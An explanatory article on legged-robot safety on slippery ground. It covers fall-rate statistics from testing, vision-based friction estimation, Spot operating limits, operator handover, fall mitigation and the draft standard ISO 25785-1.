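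A large fleet can measure improvements that a small trial would miss. If Spot robots fell once every 300 hours on average with the older controller, the fleet would have about 20 falls in 6,000 hours of walking, which it completes in three weeks. A new controller that halved the rate would average ten. Falls occur at random, so the count would be 12 or fewer in about 4% of such periods with the old controller and about 79% with the new one. Three weeks are therefore usually enough to detect a halving, while one robot walking nine hours a day would need almost two years to collect the same data.

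### What a test without falls can prove

If a robot falls at a constant average rate λ, and each fall is independent of the others, the probability of no falls during an exposure T is

P(no falls) = e^(−λT)

The exposure can be a time or a distance. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a test without falls would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / T ≈ 3 / T

The robots covered 1.7 kilometres without a fall in the underground final, so the test cannot rule out a rate as high as 3 / 1.7, or about 1.8 falls per kilometre. This figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the likely rate.

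To show with the same confidence that a robot averages at least 300 hours between falls, a team needs about 900 hours of testing without a fall. If the robot falls once, the bound rises to about 4.7 / T, so the team needs about 1,420 hours in total. If it falls twice, the team needs about 1,890 hours.

A robot that only just meets the target, averaging 300 hours between falls, has a 5% chance of passing this test by completing 900 hours without one. For a 90% chance, it would have to average about 8,500 hours between falls. A longer test that permits a few falls is fairer to a good robot, as long as the team fixes the length and the permitted number of falls in advance. If the team instead restarts the clock after every fall, a robot that averages 300 hours has about a 64% chance of completing 900 hours without a fall at least once in 20 attempts.

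For separate trials, Weng and colleagues give the corresponding formula. The number of runs without a failure must be at least

N = ln β / ln(1 − ε)

where ε is the highest acceptable failure rate per run and 1 − β is the confidence. They used a rate of 2% and a confidence of 99.9%, which requires 342 runs in a row.

| Highest acceptable failure rate per run | Runs needed for 95% confidence | Runs needed for 99.9% confidence |
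|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 135 |
| 2% | 149 | 342 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |

Most trials on real robots are far smaller. The 85 tile steps climbed without a fall are among the larger samples, and they come from a single staircase. *TTT-Parkour* (2026) uses five trials per real condition and 1,000 per simulated condition in each evaluation. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and 1,000 out of 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. But the 0.3% figure applies to the simulated robot, and running more simulations cannot reveal an error in the simulator.

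### Chosen routes, attentive operators and new software

The calculation applies only to the conditions of the test. Weng and colleagues criticise overall fall rates because a single number does not show where the robot is safe. Suppose a robot completes 900 hours without a fall but spends only 1% of that time on wet stairs. The overall upper bound is one fall every 300 hours, but the bound for wet stairs, based on only nine hours, is one fall every three hours. If the robot's planner avoids wet stairs altogether, the test provides no direct evidence about them.

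Repeated routes, like those of Spot's customers, also weaken the evidence. If a loop takes half an hour, 900 hours is 1,800 laps over the same floor. A test that runs only in summer, however long it lasts, provides no evidence about how a robot walks on ice.

An attentive operator can also make a controller look better than it is. If the operator prevents nine out of ten falls by slowing the robot or steering it around puddles, 900 hours without a fall show only that the controller alone would fall no more than once in 30 hours. Testers can correct for this by recording every intervention and counting it as a fall unless they can tell from the logs that the robot would have stayed up. The uncorrected figure describes the operator and robot together, so it is the relevant one for customers whose operators will work in the same way.

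Changing the controller also weakens the evidence. If a team tests one version for 600 hours and its successor for 300, both without a fall, only the last 300 hours are direct evidence about the new version. They support a bound of one fall per 100 hours, whereas all 900 would support one per 300. The earlier hours are still useful evidence if the change was small, but it is hard to tell whether a change to a neural network is small, because retraining can alter every weight. The safest approach is to start counting again. A fleet that runs 2,000 hours a week can collect 900 new hours in just over three days. One robot that walks nine hours a day needs 100 days, and its developers may well change the controller again before then.

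## What can be done once a dangerous surface is known?

Suppose a robot has fallen on the greased plate at the top of the stairs, and its developers know why. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the car standard behind the term "triggering condition", names four kinds of measure for such a case: modifying the system, restricting its functions, handing authority over to a person, and addressing reasonably foreseeable misuse. Unlike a car maker, who cannot repair the road, a plant owner can also fix the pump and glue a gritty strip onto the plate, which may cost less than any change to the robot. The four measures matter most where nobody can treat the ground, such as on an icy path.

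### Changing the controller and the feet

The most direct fix is to retrain the policy on the failure, as Boston Dynamics does with falls from its test fleet. The simulator then needs a realistic friction value for the surface. *QuadVerse* (2026) uses a language model to make a first guess for each type of surface, then refines the value in areas where slips are likely by replaying recordings of the real robot's walking in the simulator. These recordings probably have to include real slips, because a similar method used by Dai and colleagues badly overestimated the grip of a slippery floor.

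Different feet may also help. In the wet-stairs example, the robot slipped because its overhanging foot needed a μ of 0.35 and the stairs provided only 0.25. With a radius of five centimetres instead of three, the foot would need only about 0.20 at the same overhang. But a larger foot is heavier to swing and takes up more of the tread, and it may not help on other ground. Fuhrer and colleagues saw little difference between three kinds of feet on loose soil.

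Neither change lets the robot detect the grease before stepping on it. If a camera could recognise the plate from two metres away, a robot walking at one metre per second would have two seconds to slow down, rather than the few tenths of a second it has once a foot starts to slide.

### How a robot labels its own pictures

A network that estimates grip from images must be trained on many pictures of ground whose grip is known, but people cannot determine a friction coefficient from a photograph. A walking robot can collect these examples itself, because it can photograph the ground and then measure the grip when it steps there a moment later.

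Chen, Frey and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to the ANYmal robot in *Identifying Terrain Physical Parameters from Vision*. They first trained a network in simulation, where the true values are available, to estimate friction and stiffness under each foot from one second of body readings and nearby terrain heights. On the real robot, this network estimates both values at each foothold, and the software uses them to label the pixels that show the same spot in earlier camera images. A second network learns to predict these labels from the images, so it can also estimate friction and stiffness for ground the robot has not touched. It keeps learning while the robot walks.

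In simulation, the first network's average error was 0.15 for friction, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.46 for stiffness, on a scale from 1 to 10. It estimated a friction coefficient of about 0.6 for a floor where the true value was 0.95, because when a foot doesn't slip, one can infer only a minimum value for friction. This error matters little, since both values mean good grip.

Chen and colleagues trained the image network on 22 pictures from a laboratory with a wet whiteboard on the floor. In one picture, the network estimated an average friction coefficient of 0.22 for the whiteboard and 0.60 for the floor. To check such estimates, the researchers replayed short pieces of the robot's walk in the simulator with ten different friction coefficients. Values up to 0.2 best fitted the slips on the whiteboard, and values of 0.3 or more fitted the floor. But the method misjudged the stiffness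 of a foam board five centimetres thick.

Fortin, Larrivée-Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *TACOS*, get their labels without a simulator. They use the error that a sliding foot causes in the state estimator. Throughout each contact, the software compares the position of a foot that had not moved with the position that the joint angles give. The score for the foothold is

score = largest gap during the contact / 8 cm

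so a gap of four centimetres gives 0.5. A foot that sinks or loses its support also produces a gap, which makes the score useful on mud as well as ice.

To check the score, two people reviewed close-up videos of 1,716 footsteps on an ice rink, a pile of logs and a slippery 45-degree slope, and marked 275 as unstable. The score's average precision in detecting these was 0.96, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 for the best earlier method and 0.16 for guessing. The researchers tuned every method on the same footsteps they tested it on, so these figures are probably somewhat too high.

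### How well can a camera predict a slip?

Predicting the score from an image is much harder than measuring it after the step. Fortin and colleagues tested their image network on three outdoor walks they had not used for training. The rank correlation between predicted and measured scores was about 0.55, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It rose to 0.69 when the network also received the camera's tilt and the scores of the robot's most recent steps. Recent scores help because the next step usually lands on similar ground. At the greased plate, they would mislead the network because they all come from steps on dry concrete.

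Bricarello, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots*, trained a network to predict how far each foot of a Go2 robot would slide. The average error was 4.7 millimetres, but most contacts involve little sliding, and the predictions accounted for only 41% of the variation. The network also predicted the ratio of sideways to normal force, with an average error of 0.03. That ratio measures the grip a foot used rather than the grip available, so a gentle step on concrete can produce a lower ratio than a hard step on a slippery floor. The test surfaces were a laboratory floor, two kinds of foam, artificial grass and rubber, all of which had appeared in training.

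A network that keeps learning can forget old surfaces. Bricarello and colleagues therefore accept an update only if it improves predictions for recent contacts and worsens those for a stored set of old contacts by no more than 0.15%. After the robot had met three new surfaces, the network's error on the original laboratory floor had grown by 0.80% with this check and 0.92% without it. The benefit was small, but the test was short and the network forgot little even without the check.

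With all three methods, the robot has to slip on a dangerous surface before it can learn to recognise it. *Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation* (Prajapati, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by taking friction labels from published values for materials such as asphalt, tile and ice. The network first predicts how the material reflects light at many wavelengths, which can separate materials that look alike to a camera, and then estimates friction. But published values cannot account for worn feet or for how much water is on the ice.

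### From a warning to a safer step

A friction estimate prevents a fall only if the controller can use it. Prajapati and colleagues used their estimates to set the friction limit in a model-based controller, which cautiously used the lowest estimate in view. The robot stayed up in all 1,000 simulated runs, compared with 79% when the controller assumed a friction coefficient of 0.5 everywhere. The true values went down to 0.05, so the fixed assumption was bound to fail on the most slippery floors. On a whiteboard covered in cooking oil, a real Go1 slipped and failed with a fixed value but stayed stable with the estimates. The researchers do not say how often they repeated this test.

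A learned policy may have no input for a warning about a dangerous surface. ANYmal's usual policy accepts only speed commands, so Fortin and colleagues replaced it with one that accepts target footholds. For each step, a planner searches for a foothold within 25 centimetres of the normal landing point, weighing the predicted instability against the distance from that point.

They then sent the robot along the same 50-metre forest path twice, once with a map of ground heights alone and once with the image-based map. On the height map, a mudhole looked smooth and a foot sank into it, while harmless vegetation looked like a barrier. The image-based map showed both correctly, and the robot stepped around fallen branches. One run with each map shows that the system works, but not that it reduces falls. Bricarello and colleagues tested navigation only in simulation.

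False alarms also limit what the robot should do with a warning. Suppose one foothold in a hundred is slippery, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the safe ones. Only about one alarm in seven is real. That rate is acceptable if the robot just slows down for a second, but not if it calls an operator every time. The detector also misses a fifth of the slippery footholds, so the robot still needs a policy that can adapt after a slip.

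### Limits on surface, slope, stairs and speed

The standard's second kind of measure keeps the robot away from the hazard without changing the robot. Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* (copyright 2019) lists surfaces on which customers may and may not use the robot. Some details may have changed, since Boston Dynamics has published a newer manual, *Spot Instructions for Use* (2023). The basic limits seem stable, however. *Limitations & Safety*, a page by Emesent, which makes equipment for Spot to carry, gives much the same list of surfaces, and a Boston Dynamics sales sheet (2026) gives the same maximum slope.

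| Condition | Older Spot guide | Newer documents |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted surfaces | Low carpet, clean dry pavement, grass, gravel, packed dirt and sand | Same list from Emesent |
| Surfaces to avoid | Ice, wet grass, other slippery surfaces, netting and mesh | Same list from Emesent |
| Slope | Up to 30 degrees | Up to 30 degrees |
| Steps | Stairs with a rise of about 18 cm and treads 25 to 28 cm deep | Steps up to 30 cm high |
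| Light | "Sufficient lighting" | More than 2 lux |
| Temperature | −20 to 45 °C | −20 to 55 °C |

The older guide permits grass and light rain but forbids wet grass, so a shower can put a robot outside its limits in the middle of a patrol. The slope limit also depends on grip. If rain lowers the friction coefficient to 0.3, the robot can stand on slopes of up to about 17 degrees. The guide describes a friction setting, normally 0.6, that makes Spot take slower and smaller steps when lowered, but the operator has to notice the wet floor and change the setting.

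Limits on stairs vary more between manufacturers. The guide rules out grated and open stairs for Spot, whereas ANYbotics advertises ANYmal as safe on open grated stairs. The advertisement is a weaker basis for planning than an operating limit because it does not state the slope, speed or wetness at which the claim holds. Extra equipment can also invalidate a limit. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* recommends a payload of at most about 20 kilograms and warns that stability may degrade as the load increases.

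A speed limit can help even if nobody knows that the floor is slippery. A robot that takes t seconds to react and then brakes on level ground needs a distance of

v × t + v² / (2μg)

to stop. Spot's top speed is 1.6 metres per second, according to the sales sheet. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a μ of 0.1, it would need about 1.8 metres, which is most of the roughly two metres that its depth cameras cover. At 0.7 metres per second, it would need 46 centimetres. A plant could therefore have its robots slow to 0.7 metres per second within two metres of any staircase. The software can do this using only a map of the building, whereas a rule against wet floors requires someone to detect the water.

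### Handing over to an operator

A robot's operator, unlike a driver already inside a car, may be in another building and see the ground only through the robot's cameras. The robot therefore has to be able to wait safely until the operator responds, which it can usually do on a level floor. The older guide describes how Spot sits down, switches off its motors and prompts the operator to intervene if it loses track of its position on a recorded route.

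On a staircase, the handover has to happen earlier. For example, the robot could stop a metre before the first step, send pictures and wait for the operator to confirm that the stairs are dry and empty. The operator could then steer the robot down or send it another way. Similarly, the older guide forbids recorded missions on stairs and elevated platforms and tells operators to supervise missions everywhere else.

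This measure fails if the robot loses its connection to the controller. According to the guide, Spot sits down three seconds after losing contact and switches off its motors after eight. On stairs or a slope, it may slide or fall as it tries to sit. A flight of 12 steps, each 18 centimetres high and 28 deep, is about four metres long, so a robot descending at 0.4 metres per second needs ten seconds. Even if Spot kept walking after losing contact at the top, its motors would switch off before it reached the bottom.

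A robot that loses contact with its operator on stairs could continue to the next landing and sit there. But nobody could stop it remotely if a person walked onto the stairs, so a team that chooses this response has to block access to the stairs or give the robot a reliable way to detect people.

### Stopping and falling with less harm

Spot's other ways to stop have their own risks. A regular stop leaves it standing with its motors on, which is usually the best choice on stairs but does not help if the feet have too little grip. On a 20-degree ramp with a μ of 0.3, a standing robot slides and reaches about 1.5 metres per second after two metres. An emergency stop makes the robot collapse, so the older guide tells operators not to use it on stairs if stopping would do more harm than letting the robot continue.

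Once a fall is unavoidable, the robot can only try to soften it, so its software must first recognise that moment. By the pendulum formula v × √(h/g), a robot that tips sideways at 0.5 metres per second, with its centre of mass 50 centimetres high, has to place its feet about 11 centimetres beyond that centre to stop the fall with one step. The feet will only hold there if μ is at least about 0.23, which dry concrete provides and the greased plate does not. The software could therefore treat the fall as certain on the plate, but only if the friction were known. If it underestimated the friction on good ground, the robot would prepare to fall instead of taking a step that would have kept it upright.

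The older guide says that when Spot detects a fall, its "smart freeze" function cushions the movement of its legs to limit damage. Cushioning reduces the average force by stopping the robot over a longer distance. If a robot drops freely for 48 centimetres and stops over the next 2, the average force is 25 times its weight. If its legs begin to resist after 30 centimetres and yield over the next 20, the average force is only 2.5 times its weight. The robot has little time to react, since a free drop of 30 centimetres takes about a quarter of a second.

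Cushioning protects the robot more than anyone below. The guide warns that a fall from a height can cause serious injury or death, and tells people to stay at least two metres from the bottom of a staircase and from any open side. This distance may be too short on a slippery floor. A robot that reaches the bottom at three metres per second slides about 0.9 metres if μ is 0.5, but about 3.1 metres if μ is 0.15. A plant with greasy floors would need a larger exclusion zone, or a gate that stays closed while the robot is on the stairs.

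### Mistakes that a manufacturer can foresee

ISO's car standard covers misuse that a developer can reasonably foresee, but not deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. For robots, many of the likely mistakes involve forgotten settings. The older Spot guide suggests turning off ground height detection in tall grass, which can improve performance but leaves the robot "essentially blind" and feeling its way by contact. An operator who forgets to turn detection back on may then send the robot down a staircase. Software could prevent the robot from starting on stairs until the setting is back on, so that safety doesn't depend on the operator remembering a warning in the manual.

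Another foreseeable mistake is to record a route on a dry day and replay it after rain. Spot compares what its sensors detect with the recorded surroundings and adapts to small changes, but it may not detect that a floor is wet, because water doesn't change the floor's shape. The controller app could prompt the operator to report rain or ice before each outdoor patrol, or use weather data to block the route automatically.

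People may also walk under a robot on stairs because they do not know it can fall. A photograph in Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release 3.3* shows the robot climbing stairs with amber caution lights on. The lights attract attention, but a visitor still has to know where to stand. The older guide makes the operator responsible for training everyone who may come near the robot.

Contracts are a weaker safeguard because they do not stop anyone from sending a robot onto ice, although they can help settle who is responsible after an accident. For example, Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) makes safe use conditional on following the documentation and rules out use in homes.

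### A planned standard for robots that balance

No published ISO standard covers these measures for industrial legged robots. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance actively. The standards for industrial robots do not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the one for personal care robots does not cover industrial sites. ISO is drafting another standard for industrial mobile robots, but that draft also excludes robots that balance actively.

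ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. In June 2025 it was still a working draft, titled *Robotics — Part 1*, at stage 20.60 of ISO's approval process. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, at stage 30.20, and national bodies were commenting on it. A wider vote normally follows before publication. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version that began in January 2026.

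The draft applies to robots that could become unstable without power, including quadrupeds, bipeds and balancing wheeled robots, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It covers significant hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse. It excludes extreme climates, freezers, potentially explosive atmospheres and robots that a person steers all the time. It also excludes nuclear plants and underground sites such as mines, which are among the places where legged robots have proved most useful.

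The only ground condition mentioned in ISO's public summary is "varying elevations". The summary gives no friction value and does not mention wet floors or soft surfaces, so it is unclear whether the draft itself includes tests for them. *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) lists falls and interaction with terrain among the hazards that existing standards do not cover well. Sharif founded a company that sells robot safety software, so he has a commercial interest in this gap, but the scopes of the existing standards support his point.

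ISO plans a Part 2 on integrating these robots into particular applications. Requirements for a specific corridor, such as a speed limit near the stairs or a gate at the bottom, may fit better in Part 2, because a manufacturer cannot know every floor its robot will walk on.
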